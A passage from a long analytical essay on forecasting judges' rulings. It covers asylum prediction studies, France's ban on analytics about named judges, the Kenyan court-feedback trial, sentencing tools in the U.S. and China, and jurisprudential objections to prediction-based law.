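If the judge matters this much, a forecaster should be able to predict many rulings before the hearing. Dunn and colleagues tried this with 602,500 asylum records. They used a random forest, the method that Katz and colleagues applied to the Supreme Court, and gave it only information available when the court notifies the applicant of the first hearing. Judges had granted 35 per cent of the claims, so always guessing "denied" would be right 65 per cent of the time.

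Knowing only which judge had the case raised the accuracy to 71 per cent, and adding the applicant's nationality raised it to 76. The full model, which also used details such as the hearing location, the type of case and whether the applicant had a lawyer, reached 82 per cent. The paper's abstract gives a figure of 80 per cent for the judge and nationality alone, which doesn't match the paper's results.

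Even the six-point gain from knowing the judge does not all come from differences in how judges decide. Cases are randomly assigned to judges only within a court, and a judge usually sits in one court, so the judge's identity also indicates which city the case is in and whether the applicants are mostly detainees. The test may also have been too easy, because Dunn and colleagues apparently held back a random set of cases, which Stiglitz warns against, instead of the latest years.

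Dunn and colleagues found that the most predictable judges held fewer hearings before ruling, and suggest that these judges may be making up their minds too early. That would be a serious failing, and outsiders could hardly detect it without a forecast. The pattern could also have more innocent explanations, since a judge who refuses nearly everyone is easy to predict whatever the reason, and a court with many simple cases needs fewer hearings. A high predictability score, like an unusual grant rate, is a reason to read some of the judge's files.

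Forecasts can also be useful to applicants. Dunn and colleagues note that asylum seekers may believe their case rests on their story and not realise how much depends on the judge. They suggest that legal clinics, which have more applicants than they can help, could use forecasts to estimate each person's chances. If a clinic turned away people with strict judges, those people would be more likely to face the judge without a lawyer and lose, so the forecast would have helped cause the result it predicted. A clinic could instead send its best lawyers to the strictest judges, which would make the forecasts less accurate and the system fairer.

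### The French ban and legal research

A French team could not lawfully repeat the American asylum studies with judges' names taken from published rulings. Malcolm Langford and Mikael Rask Madsen, who study courts themselves, criticised the law for this in *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (Verfassungsblog, 2019). They argue that the ban covers statistical research as well as commercial software, and perhaps also ordinary legal scholarship that attributes a doctrine to particular judges, as American lawyers do when they write about "the Warren Court".

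They are clearly right about statistical research, because the offence has no exception for it. Their point about ordinary scholarship is less certain. French courts don't publish dissents, so scholars there have less reason to attribute a doctrine to one judge. But a professor who traced a change in the case law to the arrival of a new presiding judge would be analysing that judge's practice in the ordinary sense of those words. A cautious researcher might choose another subject, even though there are no known prosecutions.

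Langford and Madsen believe the French law violates the right to free expression in Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A state may restrict that right for a legitimate aim, but only as far as necessary. They accept that France can point to such an aim, since the European Court of Human Rights has allowed states to protect judges against "destructive attacks that are essentially unfounded". Their main objection is that France banned all research on named judges, with a heavy penalty, when a narrower law would have been enough. The Court's wording also fits the French offence badly, because the offence covers correct statistics, which are not unfounded. An exception for non-commercial research would answer much of this criticism, though journalists would still be barred from comparing judges.

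A reader commenting below the article raises a problem for litigants. Someone who asks a court to remove a judge for bias usually has to analyse how that judge has behaved. A litigant who cited the judge's past rulings in support of the request might commit the offence while seeking a fair trial.

The article is weaker on the research that provoked the law. Langford and Madsen find the evidence of bias in French asylum cases, from the work behind Supralegem, compelling because the sample was large and the cases were randomly distributed among judges. But they do not explain how the French courts distributed the cases, and a large sample does not correct for an unequal mix. In the example of judges A and B, a thousand times as many cases would produce the same false gap.

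### Public trials and bulk data

Supporters of the ban reply that a public trial is different from a searchable file of every judge's rulings. People who attend a hearing see the whole case, including the evidence and the people affected, but someone who downloads a million rulings can build a profile of a judge without reading any of them. The USM's worry about privacy and safety extends to everyone named in a ruling, including the parties. In *Amendement N°360*, Huyghe, Attal and colleagues (2026) write that the proposal to remove names is meant to stop people from profiling court staff with generative AI.

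This reply is stronger in France than in the United States because of French tradition. Verfassungsblog cites the anthropologist Bruno Latour's view that the obscurity of the process is one of the foundations of French justice. If he is right, a profile of one judge misdescribes how the ruling came about.

The reply refutes the claim that, because trials are public, every reuse of their records must be allowed. It does not answer the argument from equal treatment, because bulk data can expose injustices that public trials cannot. A person could watch a Miami courtroom for a week without learning that the judge down the corridor grants asylum many times as often as the one they are watching.

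But researchers can expose differences between judges without publishing names. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues had to know which judge made each decision, yet they labelled the judges with numbers in their graphs. Readers can see that the outcome of an asylum claim in Miami depends heavily on which judge hears it, without learning who the judges are. A country could therefore let researchers compare judges under pseudonyms and still keep the rankings away from newspapers. The case for publishing names has to rest on other grounds, chiefly what the person in front of the judge is entitled to know.

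### Who knows about the judge

Lawyers forecast judges' decisions without any software. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues report that many American lawyers believe they can predict a case's outcome only once they learn who will decide it. A client pays for that knowledge along with the rest of the lawyer's experience. About a third of the asylum seekers in the immigration courts the study covered had no lawyer. Publishing judges' records would give these people some of the knowledge that others get from a well-connected lawyer.

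Secrecy may widen this gap. K/Bidi and colleagues warned in 2026 that if France removed judges' names from public data, well-funded companies could keep building their own databases while citizens and independent researchers lost access. Houlié likewise feared that private companies would take control of data that ought to be a common good. Both were discussing the removal of names, but critics of the ban itself suspected in 2019 that law firms would keep briefing clients confidentially about judges, according to Legal Futures' *French law banning naming of judges "will not stop analytics"*.

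Philippe Glaser, a technology lawyer in Paris, told Legal Futures that French litigants could not choose a court to get a particular judge, because nobody can know the exact panel in advance. A private profile of a judge is therefore less useful for deciding where to file, but it is still useful once the parties learn who is on the panel.

The United States permits all of this. By 2019, lawyers there could buy statistics on judges from several companies, including Lex Machina, which the legal publisher LexisNexis had acquired in 2015 (ABA Journal, *France bans publishing of judicial analytics and prompts criminal penalty*). Newer tools, including Pre/Dicta, general-purpose chatbots and the system Katyal used in 2025, forecast what named judges will do. Legal Futures found in 2019 that litigation analytics was spreading in Britain through start-ups such as Solomonic and CourtQuant.

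Legal permission does not make access equal. Katyal's client had a custom-built system, and the companies sell mainly to law firms. TRAC is the best American example of equal access. Its researchers obtain the immigration courts' records through freedom-of-information requests, as *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* explains, and put reports on individual judges online. That takes a university willing to do the work and a government that releases the data. Where nobody does this, lifting a ban mainly helps those who can afford the software. An applicant without a lawyer needs free figures and a warning when a judge's low grant rate results from the cases they hear.

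## The case for showing forecasts only to judges and courts

A court could run the same analysis as a newspaper or a law firm and show the result only to the judge it describes. An immigration judge who learned in private that they grant fewer claims late in the morning could look into the reason without a reporter asking about it. Litigants would get no profile to help them choose a court. People who favour this arrangement accept that someone should compare judges but share the French unions' fear of public pressure, so they would give the comparison only to the judge, who can act on it.

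A forecast shown only to judges and courts is meant to influence the decision it predicts. If a judge reopens a file because of a forecast of refusal and then grants the claim, the forecast was useful even though it turned out wrong.

### What predictability might tell a judge

Daniel Chen, an economist in Toulouse and one of Dunn's co-authors on the asylum forecasts, has developed this idea furthest. His *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* (2018) separates facts that should affect a ruling from facts that should not. If judges treat people equally, an irrelevant fact should change neither the ruling nor how accurately a model can predict it.

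Chen's examples of irrelevant influences are hard for a judge to notice unaided. American immigration judges were one to two percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case. They were 3.7 points more likely to grant it the day after a professional football win than after a loss, and nearly all of that effect came from applicants without lawyers. These effects are small compared with the differences between judges in the same court, so removing them would make each judge more consistent but leave most of those differences in place.

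Chen also treats predictability as a warning. Like Dunn and colleagues, Chen suspects that judges are deciding too early if a model can forecast their rulings before the hearing, and adds that they may not care much about the case. Given the judge, the applicant's nationality and the date the case opened, the asylum model was 78 per cent accurate, only four points below a model that used everything recorded by the end of the case. But Chen's *Machine Learning and the Rule of Law* also treats low accuracy as a warning, because it may mean that the facts do not strongly favour either outcome and that bias has more influence on the ruling.

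High and low accuracy can both be warning signs about a judge's decisions, because the two warnings concern different moments. If a model predicts well before the hearing and its predictions don't improve with information from the hearing, that suggests the judge ignored the hearing. Poor predictions from a model that has all the relevant facts suggest that something irrelevant decided the case.

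Court databases leave out things like the quality of testimony, so data from a hearing might barely improve the model's predictions even if the judge listened closely. A judge who seems erratic may be responding to evidence missing from the database. Predictable judges also differ from one another. In Chen's data, those who usually granted asylum held more hearings than those who usually refused it. Telling a judge only that they are predictable would therefore be of little use. The judge needs to know which fact seems to be influencing the rulings, and in which cases.

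### Chen's proposals for prompting judges

Chen does not want software to start by telling judges what to decide. In a case study for DIME, the World Bank's impact-evaluation group, Chen and Manuel Ramos-Maqueda warn that judges may reject such recommendations. They cite Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received risk scores for defendants. Following the scores consistently would have reduced disparities, but judges followed them selectively and disparities grew. The scores were for defendants and did not forecast judges' decisions, but a judge could ignore a forecast just as selectively.

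Chen (2023) argues that software should instead appeal to judges' image of themselves as people who decide rightly. The software would first show judges a forecast of their own decision, based on their past rulings. Once judges were used to that, it would flag drafts that looked inconsistent or mistaken. Later it would explain the inconsistencies and give feedback, as a coach does. It would recommend a decision only at the last stage, drawing on what colleagues know.

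Chen and Ramos-Maqueda describe a tool that would alter details of a judge's old cases and estimate which changes would have led to a different ruling. If changing only the applicant's nationality turned a predicted grant into a refusal, the judge would have a specific reason to reread the file. The result would not prove prejudice, because applicants of the substituted nationality may have had weaker claims for reasons missing from the data.

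### The Kenyan trial

The largest experiment with feedback to judges, reported in *Making Information Actionable* (Chemin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), concerned delay in Kenyan courts. The researchers worked with the judiciary to send courts a one-page report on their adjournments, or hearings put off to a later date. Each adjournment delayed a case by about three months. Until 2015 the courts kept their records on paper, and nobody compiled the reasons for adjournments.

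The report gave the court's numbers of cases filed, resolved and adjourned, its clearance rate (cases resolved divided by cases filed), and the three most common reasons for adjournment. In a sample report for the magistrates' court in Baricho, 16 of the month's 29 civil adjournments happened because the court did not sit. The report added that fixing this would raise the civil clearance rate by 27 points. This is a conditional forecast, but a rough one because it is based on a past correlation between adjournments and clearance rates.

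Chemin and colleagues randomly divided all 123 court stations in the country into three groups of 41. One group received no reports. In another, only the judges received them. In the third, the accountability arm, reports went to both the judges and the local Court User Committee, where lawyers, police, prosecutors and residents meet court staff. This tested whether outside scrutiny would add anything. The first report went out in February 2019, and four more followed at quarterly intervals from August 2021 to August 2022.

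The single report had no detectable effect. The repeated reports reduced adjournments in the High Courts, and the reduction continued after the reports stopped. The repeated reports had no measurable effect in the magistrates' courts, which handle most cases. The table shows Chemin and colleagues' estimates for the High Courts, combining both groups that received reports.

| Share of High Court appearances adjourned | Control courts in 2018 | Estimated effect of repeated reports |
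|---|---|---|
| All appearances | 6.3% | 4.3 points lower |
| Hearings only | 18% | 7 points lower |
| All appearances, adjourned because of the court itself | 1.4% | 3.5 points lower |

Chemin and colleagues calculate that the reports prevented about 19,000 adjournments. They also write that the reports halved adjournments at hearings, but the estimated fall of 7 points from 18 per cent is closer to two-fifths and only borderline significant. In the last row, a rate of 1.4 per cent cannot have fallen by 3.5 points, and the courts that received reports had started at about the same level. Adjournments of this kind must therefore have risen in the control courts, and the reports mostly prevented a similar rise elsewhere. That is still a real benefit, but the paper overstates it when it suggests at one point that the reports nearly abolished adjournments.

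Cases filed between August and December 2021 ended 107 days sooner in courts that received reports. Chemin and colleagues describe this as a reduction of about 10 per cent from an average duration of 993 days. But their data end in March 2023, so the cases in this comparison had lasted at most about 19 months, and the figure may not hold for slower ones. Fewer adjournments also can't easily explain a reduction of 107 days. If a case had four hearings, and each was 7 percentage points less likely to be adjourned for three months, the case would end about 25 days sooner on average. Chemin and colleagues suggest that delays compound, or that judges who saw their clearance rates worked harder in general.

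The accountability arm added almost nothing, since the effects were nearly identical whether or not the committee saw the report. This reverses the finding in *Data Science for Justice* (Chemin, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an early draft based on less data, which attributed a 22 per cent cut in case duration to the accountability arm. The newer result supports keeping feedback inside the courts, at least where the alternative is a local committee. It is weaker evidence about newspapers, which have a much larger audience.

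However, the feedback was not private. The reports came through the judiciary's internal mail with instructions from the Chief Justice to act on them, and the clearance rate already influenced promotions and transfers. Chemin and colleagues conclude that judges made more effort because their superiors could see the figures. That is plausible, since most of the reduction was in adjournments caused by the court, especially by absent judges, who already knew about their own absences. But no group of judges received the reports without their superiors' involvement, so the trial does not establish how much effect private feedback would have had.

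The trial measured speed, not the content of rulings. Chemin and colleagues checked whether faster work was worse, and found no significant increase in appeals or in cases closed early. The appeal measure is weak because it recorded no appeals in the control courts before the trial. Even a good measure of appeals would not show whether judges had become fairer, and the reports were not meant to make them fairer.

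### The American sentencing tool

The nearest American example that covers the content of decisions is the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Judiciary Sentencing Information* platform. Federal sentencing guidelines use a table with rows for the seriousness of the offence and columns for the defendant's criminal record. Each cell gives an advisory range in months. For a given cell and main guideline, the platform finds everyone sentenced in the past five years and shows how their sentences compared with the range, what share went to prison, and the average and median prison term.

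The Commission designed the platform for judges, but anyone can use it. It is still relevant here because its national figures give judges feedback without naming any of them. A judge must first calculate the guideline range and may then consider the figures or ignore them. The Commission says the figures are not a recommendation and takes no position on how much weight judges should give them.

Even a plain average depends on choices that a busy judge may not notice. By default, the platform leaves people on probation out of the average. If six of ten defendants in a cell went to prison for 20 months and four got probation, the platform would show an average of 20 months. A judge who selected the option to include sentences without prison would see 12 months. The platform also leaves out most defendants who got a lower sentence for helping prosecutors. When the platform launched, defence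 lawyers objected that such exclusions would push sentences up.

Judges differ enough for a comparison to be useful. TRAC found in 2021 that in half of federal courthouses, the judges' median prison sentences differed by 16 months or more, though differences in their cases may explain some of that. This does not show whether the platform narrows these gaps. U.S. Courts (2023) announced a two-year pilot in which the courts' research agency would put the platform's figures into presentence reports in some districts and compare those districts with others. The pilot tests a stronger intervention than the website, because judges read a presentence report before every sentencing but have to seek out the website themselves.

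Even a meaningless number can affect the sentence a judge chooses. Carlton Fields' *Challenging Sentencing Guidelines With Comparable Cases* describes an experiment in which experienced German judges read about a shoplifter and rolled loaded dice that always came up 3 or 9. They then said whether the sentence should be longer or shorter than that number of months. Judges who rolled a 9 chose an average sentence of eight months, compared with five months for those who rolled a 3.

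Psychologists call this anchoring. The sentences of comparable defendants are better information than dice, so a judge may be right to move towards them. But the experiment suggests that the judge would also move towards a badly calculated average. In an article whose abstract beSpacific reproduces, the federal judge Mark Bennett argued that the guideline range already anchors judges without their knowing it. To counteract this, he proposed rearranging the numbers in presentence reports and adding others. A court could also ask judges to write down a provisional sentence before they see any average.

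### Warnings in China and plans in South Korea

Chinese courts have gone further, with software that checks a judge's draft against earlier rulings. In a criminal case, it typically extracts the charge and the facts that affect the sentence, such as the amount stolen or a confession. It then finds earlier judgments with similar features, estimates the sentence they imply and measures how far the draft departs from it. If the gap is too large, the software warns the judge. In some courts it also alerts the head of the judge's division or the court president.

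Guidance from China's Supreme People's Court in 2020 requires judges to search for similar cases in some situations, such as when the law lacks a clear rule or the court president asks for a search. Judges must take account of the Court's official "guiding cases" but can choose whether to consider other similar rulings. Under the Court's 2022 opinion on AI, software output is only for reference and the judge remains responsible for the ruling. But rules from 2015 allow a court president to ask a judge to report on a case that may conflict with earlier rulings. The president cannot change the result directly but can send the case to the court's adjudication committee, whose decision binds the judge.

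Apparently no one has tested the warnings in a randomised trial like Kenya's. A court could count how often judges change a draft after a warning, but that would show only that the warnings influence judges. A fall in the number of warnings would be just as hard to interpret, because a judge can avoid them by giving the usual sentence without much thought.

It is unclear whether South Korea plans anything similar. Its December 2025 roadmap includes improving the sentencing system, which could mean anything from a table of past sentences to a warning. Choi and Oh want designers to build judicial independence and the duty to give reasons into any forecasting software from the start. They also want separate forecasts of guilt, the legal provision that applies and the sentence. This matters because a judge who sees a likely sentence while still weighing the evidence may start to assume a conviction.

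### When advice becomes an order

Advice becomes more like an order as the consequences of ignoring it become more serious. American and Chinese judges are both formally free to disagree with the software. An American judge can depart from the platform's average without explaining why, and the platform does not report the departure to anyone. But if a warning about a Chinese judge's draft reaches the court president, the judge may have to defend the draft to a superior.

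The drawback is greatest where the same figures affect a judge's career. Vinceti (2024), in *Innovating Judicial Performance Evaluations*, notes that if judges need good appraisals to be promoted or to avoid a reprimand, whoever controls the appraisals can influence how they apply the law. Scholars have described such influence in Eastern Europe. Vinceti would still keep appraisals, because without them promotions can depend on connections, as a 2019 scandal in Italy suggested. A court could keep forecasts out of appraisals by having an office with no say over promotions send the forecasts to judges, and barring that office from sharing them with anyone else. This separation is harder in Chinese courts, which also give judges performance scores.

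A duty to explain departures from the forecast would tend to bias judges towards it, although the duty seems milder and judges already give reasons for their rulings. Only departures require extra work, so on a busy day a judge can save time by accepting the forecast without reading the file. A court could reduce this bias by also asking for reasons in a random sample of rulings that matched the forecast.

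The Kenyan result complicates this position because the reports seem to have worked because superiors were paying attention. That pressure was fairly harmless for attendance, since judges should turn up whichever side deserves to win. If a chief justice sent the same kind of letter about asylum grant rates, many judges would read it as an instruction to grant more or fewer claims. A court therefore cannot assume that the method that reduced absences would correct bias without threatening judges' independence. Feedback that only the judge sees would avoid this threat, but the Kenyan trial does not show that it works.

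### Whether conformity preserves past errors

A forecast based on past rulings can also lead judges to repeat past mistakes. Suppose five judges would sentence the same defendant to 12, 18, 24, 30 and 36 months, and that the right sentence is 18. The average sentence is 24. If feedback moves every judge halfway towards it, the sentences become 18, 21, 24, 27 and 30. The average error falls from about eight months to six, but the average sentence is still 24, and the judge who was right before is now three months too harsh. If every judge moved all the way to 24, the average error would still be six months.

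The next model would train on this narrower range of sentences. If the software bases its warning threshold on how much judges usually vary, a sentence that once looked ordinary would now trigger a warning. A judge who thought that courts had long punished some offence too severely would find it harder to give a lighter sentence, and other judges would see fewer examples of leniency. Chen warns that an accurate model of past decisions must reproduce their prejudices, and notes that one landmark case can overturn decades of rulings, after which the old data would be misleading.

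Which errors a judge can catch with a forecast depends on the rulings used for comparison. A forecast based on the judge's own record could reveal an unusual ruling after a bad morning, but not a lifelong prejudice, because the prejudice would have affected the earlier rulings too. Comparison with colleagues could reveal that prejudice unless they share it. To find a shared error, a court needs evidence beyond its past rulings, such as what happened to asylum seekers after it sent them home. Chen hopes that research on the consequences of rulings will make judges less indifferent to them.

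## The objection that forecasting replaces judgment, whoever sees the forecast

The proposals so far differ over who should see a forecast of a judge's ruling, but Christopher Markou, a legal scholar at the University of Nottingham, objects to forecasting itself, even if every forecast is right. Legal Theory Blog's *Markou on Judged in Advance* (2026) outlines his argument. In law, people act, a dispute arises, and a court then decides what the law required of them and publishes its reasons. Markou finds this order in the work of H. L. A. Hart, Lon Fuller and Ronald Dworkin, three leading legal philosophers who disagreed about much else. He argues that forecasting reverses the order, because once lawyers use probabilities to choose and settle cases, the forecasts become "operationally prior to judgment", and managing expectations replaces giving reasons.

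Suppose a tenant wants £10,000 from a landlord, and the claim depends on a clause in the lease that no court has interpreted. Suing would cost £3,000, and software estimates the chance of winning at 20 per cent. The claim is therefore worth £2,000 on average, less than the cost of suing, so the lawyer advises against it. The tenant has in effect lost without a court deciding what the clause means. The next tenant with the same lease will get the same advice. Greater accuracy wouldn't help, because the advice is sound if the chance really is 20 per cent. The French ban wouldn't help either, because a forecast based on the court and the type of claim doesn't use the judge's name.

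Markou calls the harm constitutive, meaning that it affects what law is, so regulating the software better would not remove it. People would lose "the space in which one acts first and is judged later". The main opponents of this view are Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie. In *The Legal Singularity* (2023), they look forward to people knowing their legal position in real time. In *Engineered Autopoiesis*, Markou (2026) treats their book as the most developed plan for reorganising law around prediction.

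Fuller is an odd authority to cite against knowing one's legal position early, because in his well-known story about a king, the subjects complain that they need to know the rules in advance so that they can act on them. The tenant would have been glad to know about the clause before signing the lease. But knowing a rule is different from knowing a probability. A tenant who knows the rule can quote it to the landlord and later to the judge, and can complain if the judge ignores it, while one who knows only that the chance of winning is 20 per cent can bargain with that number or give up.

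### Holmes and Hart on prediction

The idea that law consists of predictions is much older than the software. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes used "the law" to mean "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He asked his readers to look at the law as a bad man would, who cares nothing for right and wrong but wants to avoid prison and fines. To him, a duty to keep a contract means only that a court will order damages if he breaks it. Holmes offered this as a way for lawyers to study law, and it suits them well because a lawyer can advise the bad man without knowing whether the expected ruling would be right.

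Holmes was a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts at the time, and he could not have used his definition to decide how to rule. Hart (1961), in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, accepted that people outside the court need predictions, and that where the law is unsettled, a careful prediction is often the most a lawyer can offer. But he argued that the theory "cannot apply to the courts' own statements of a legal rule". A judge who must decide whether a rule against vehicles in a park covers bicycles could guess on Monday what they will decide on Friday, but on Friday they would still have to decide, and the guess would give them no grounds for deciding either way. A trial judge can sensibly predict what an appeal court will do, because somebody else will make that decision, but the judges of the highest court have no court above them whose decision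 they could predict.

Hart compares the judge to the official scorer in a game. The scorer's count is final, but the scorer is still applying a rule and can get it wrong. Players who call out the score apply the same rule unofficially. Hart also imagines a different game, "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer chooses. Players of that game could only predict the scorer's choice. In Hart's terms, Markou fears that parties who ask only for a probability will come to treat every court as if it were playing scorer's discretion.

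Hart thought we can predict courts mostly because judges accept rules, just as we can predict that chess players will move the bishop diagonally because they accept the rules of chess. Pre/Dicta's software, by contrast, predicts rulings without reading the complaint. If it is as accurate as the company claims, the type of case may already reveal most of what the law requires, or the rulings may depend on a good deal besides the law, which would be a problem that existed before anyone forecast them.

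Green (2014), in *Prediction Theories of Law and the Internal Point of View*, defends prediction theories as an important challenge to Hart. On Green's reading, Hart rejected them mainly because he believed that law requires officials to take the "internal point of view", treating its rules as standards for their own conduct. Prediction theorists deny that law needs this, and regard the language that goes with it as morally suspect. Their challenge is to Hart's account of what law is, and it doesn't make a forecast any more useful to a judge deciding a case, because even a judge who thinks legal rules are a fiction has to choose a side.

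### What a judge can learn from a forecast

Suppose an immigration judge hears an asylum claim and then sees a forecast that gives an 85 per cent probability of refusal. If the model was trained on the judge's own rulings, the number is evidence about the judge, who has usually refused claims with similar recorded features. It is not a reason to decide for either side, and the government's lawyer could hardly argue that the judge should refuse the claim because the judge probably will. If the judge gave the number as the ground for refusal, the applicant could challenge the software on appeal but would have no reasoning about the claim to contest.

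Northon Salomão De Oliveira, a Brazilian lawyer, turns this objection into a legal limit on AI in courts. According to Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), he argues that a court can bind the parties only if a human judge has written, and can defend, a justification specific to their case. In his view, a correlation across thousands of other cases can't provide that justification, however accurate. He would still allow software that supports the judge's decision without replacing it.

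A judge who treated the forecast as a reason for a decision would also make it useless as evidence. If the judge always followed the forecast, it would turn out right whether it predicted a refusal or a grant on the same file, and the applicant's story would make no difference.

If the model was trained on colleagues' rulings, the number means something else. When most of them refused similar claims, a judge inclined to grant this one may have overlooked something, or may be about to treat the applicant better than others in the same position. Equal treatment is a proper legal reason, but to rely on it the judge has to find the earlier cases and check that they are alike in ways that matter. The applicant's lawyer can argue that an earlier case was different, for example because the previous applicant could have moved safely to another city and this one cannot. Nobody can challenge a percentage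 this way unless the software also lists the cases behind it. A forecast can therefore prompt a judge to look for reasons, which is roughly the use Chen proposes for it.

The same holds when a forecast reveals a bias. A judge may learn that they are more likely to refuse this claim because they granted the previous one. That is a reason to distrust their first impression, but not to believe the applicant. Granting the claim to compensate would be as arbitrary as refusing it because the previous one was granted, so the judge has to go back to the file.

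Judges may find it hard to keep this distinction in mind. Chief Justice Roberts said in March 2026 that ruling against a confident prediction might take "a great deal of courage", as Stiglitz reports. A duty to give reasons offers only partial protection, because a judge can accept the number first and write the reasons afterwards. Hart discussed an older version of this problem, in which judges decide by hunch and then choose a rule that seems to fit, but he thought most rulings were not made that way. Even when judges decide intuitively, he argued, they can usually justify the result by rules they were already disposed to follow. A judge who gave in to a forecast might have no such justification, and readers of the ruling might not be able to tell.

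### Forecasting and settlement before software

Forecasting does not seem to destroy law by itself, since lawyers have always forecast judges. Holmes thought clients paid them to do it. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, traces even machine forecasting back to 1974, when Ejan Mackaay and Pierre Robillard used machine learning to predict judgments.

This is a good answer to the most general form of Markou's claim, but it doesn't show that forecasting is harmless however widely it is used. A senior lawyer's opinion is expensive, so clients buy it for cases that seem worth the money. An insurer with software can put a probability on every claim it receives. According to Stillwell and Harrington, lawyers also increasingly use general-purpose language models for forecasts, and such a model will give reasons along with the number if asked. Those reasons may be good, but no court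 has adopted them, so they don't bind anyone in the next case.

A stronger reply is that predictability is a legal virtue. Stiglitz points out that Hart, Fuller and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz all wanted law to guide people's conduct, which it can do only if people can foresee how courts will apply it. A company that foresees liability for a dangerous product has a reason to make it safer, which may prevent both the injury and the dispute. Stiglitz suggests using forecasts to find areas of law that guide people badly. His model did worst on criminal procedure, and without those cases it would have predicted 87 per cent of outcomes correctly instead of 82.

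However, a court can be predictable without guiding anyone. If one asylum judge refused every claim and another granted every claim, a forecaster could predict each outcome from the judge's name, but applicants would learn nothing about what the law requires. In a milder example, Stiglitz's own model correctly predicted 90 per cent of the cases decided in June, when the Supreme Court tends to release its most controversial rulings, compared with 67 per cent from March to May. He thinks the June cases were easier because the justices divided along familiar lines, ideological and otherwise. These are small groups of cases from a single term, but they illustrate why high accuracy is poor evidence that the law is clear.

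Parties also settled cases based on the judgment they expected long before software could forecast it, and courts have encouraged this. When the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., began naming its panels early, one of its judges, Harry Edwards, said the court was "happy to accommodate" parties who might settle to avoid certain panels, since this would reduce its caseload. Edwards denied that the choice of panel affected outcomes, but parties only had to believe that it did to have a reason to settle.

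Critics of settlement raised part of Markou's objection long before the current software existed. The law professor Owen Fiss published the article "Against Settlement" in the 1980s, and others since have worried that private agreements deprive the public of reasoned rulings. But a settlement can be fair to the people who make it. Rabb (2026), in *The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving Up Verdicts, Settlements*, reports for the insurance trade that plaintiffs' use of data and AI is raising both verdicts and settlements. Higher settlements may mean that injured people now get what a court would have awarded them, or that defendants are paying to avoid a risk that the software exaggerates. Finding out which would require comparing the settlements with rulings in similar cases, so some of those cases would still have to go to judgment.

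### When a change of degree becomes a change of kind

Some scholars now welcome decisions by algorithm as the end point of textualism, the view that judges should decide by the words of a statute. Markou counts this as confirmation, but scholars' views are weak evidence of whether courts have changed. A better test is the share of disputes that never reach a reasoned ruling.

Even a small change in that share can matter. If the number of disputes that end in a reasoned ruling falls from 40 in every 1,000 to 20, the share without one rises only from 96 to 98 per cent, but courts produce half as many explanations of the law. The loss is small if the missing 20 rulings would have repeated points that courts had already settled, but losing a ruling in the tenant's case would matter because no court has interpreted the clause in dispute.

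Stiglitz cites *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in schools. Thurgood Marshall, who argued the case, doubted that a majority of the justices would overrule the precedent that allowed segregation, and a model trained on earlier rulings would probably have forecast defeat. Marshall's side went ahead anyway, so Stiglitz expects heavy use of forecasts to slow the law's development but not stop it. He thinks the greater loss would be in minor cases, where courts adjust the law by distinguishing one set of facts from another and few people outside the field notice.

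Any drop in the number of rulings may also be self-limiting. With fewer rulings to train on, forecasts would get worse, parties would misjudge their chances more often, and more cases would go to court again. Stiglitz points out that the resulting balance might still be unhealthy.

A fall in reasoned rulings would not by itself show that forecasting caused it. State courts in the United States already decide fewer disputes over electronic consumer contracts than they used to, and legal scholars were writing about the "vanishing trial" by 2004. Arbitration and the cost of going to court could explain much of this. Researchers could use the federal appeals courts to separate the causes, because some name their panels weeks before the hearing and others only that morning. If a court moved its announcement earlier and settlements then rose just after the judges' names came out, forecasts of those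 judges would be the most likely explanation.

Whether the change is one of kind depends not only on the numbers but also on whether a person who rejects the forecast can still get a ruling. If a court dismissed every claim with a forecast chance of success below 25 per cent, the tenant would lose because of the forecast, and no judge would owe them an explanation. None of the courts discussed so far does this, but lawyers and the companies that fund lawsuits could produce nearly the same result without any change in the law. Today a tenant whose lawyer is pessimistic can try another, who may see something in the clause that the first one missed. If every lawyer and funder relied on the same model and cut-off, the second opinion would always match the first, and a tenant who was turned down and couldn't afford to sue alone would never get a ruling on the clause.

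## Whether a published forecast can be accurate, and what rewarding accuracy does

Since judges and parties can react to a forecast, a forecaster has to predict behaviour that depends partly on the prediction. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that this problem made economic forecasting impossible. He reasoned that any forecast with enough authority and reach would change economic activity and so invalidate itself, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023). A forecaster could publish a figure corrected for this reaction, but people would then react to that figure too, and the corrections might never end.

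Two papers published in 1954 showed that a forecaster can escape this regress. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices. Herbert Simon studied elections, in which a published poll may draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. All three looked for a forecast that comes true when people react to it.

### When a self-consistent forecast exists

Suppose someone publishes a forecast of the share of asylum claims that a judge will grant next year. If the forecast is f, the judge will grant a share R(f), where R is called the reaction function. A forecast is self-consistent if R(f) = f. The 1954 result is that at least one self-consistent forecast exists if R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the share granted jump.

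The share of claims a judge grants must be between 0 and 1, so the true rate R(f) is at or above the forecast f when f is 0 and at or below it when f is 1. If R(f) changes without jumping as f rises, the two must be equal for at least one forecast from 0 to 1.

Suppose a judge would grant 40 per cent of claims without seeing a forecast, but moves halfway towards any forecast f that is published. The judge's grant rate is then R(f) = 0.20 + 0.5f. A forecast of 0.30 would be wrong because it would produce a rate of 0.35, but a forecast of 0.40 would be accurate.

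A legal clinic that reads the forecasts can break the continuity condition. Suppose a judge grants 70 per cent of claims when the applicant has a lawyer and 30 per cent when the applicant has none, and the clinic sends a lawyer to everyone whose forecast chance of success is below 0.5. Then R(f) is 0.7 for forecasts below 0.5 and 0.3 for all others, so no forecast matches the grant rate it leads to.

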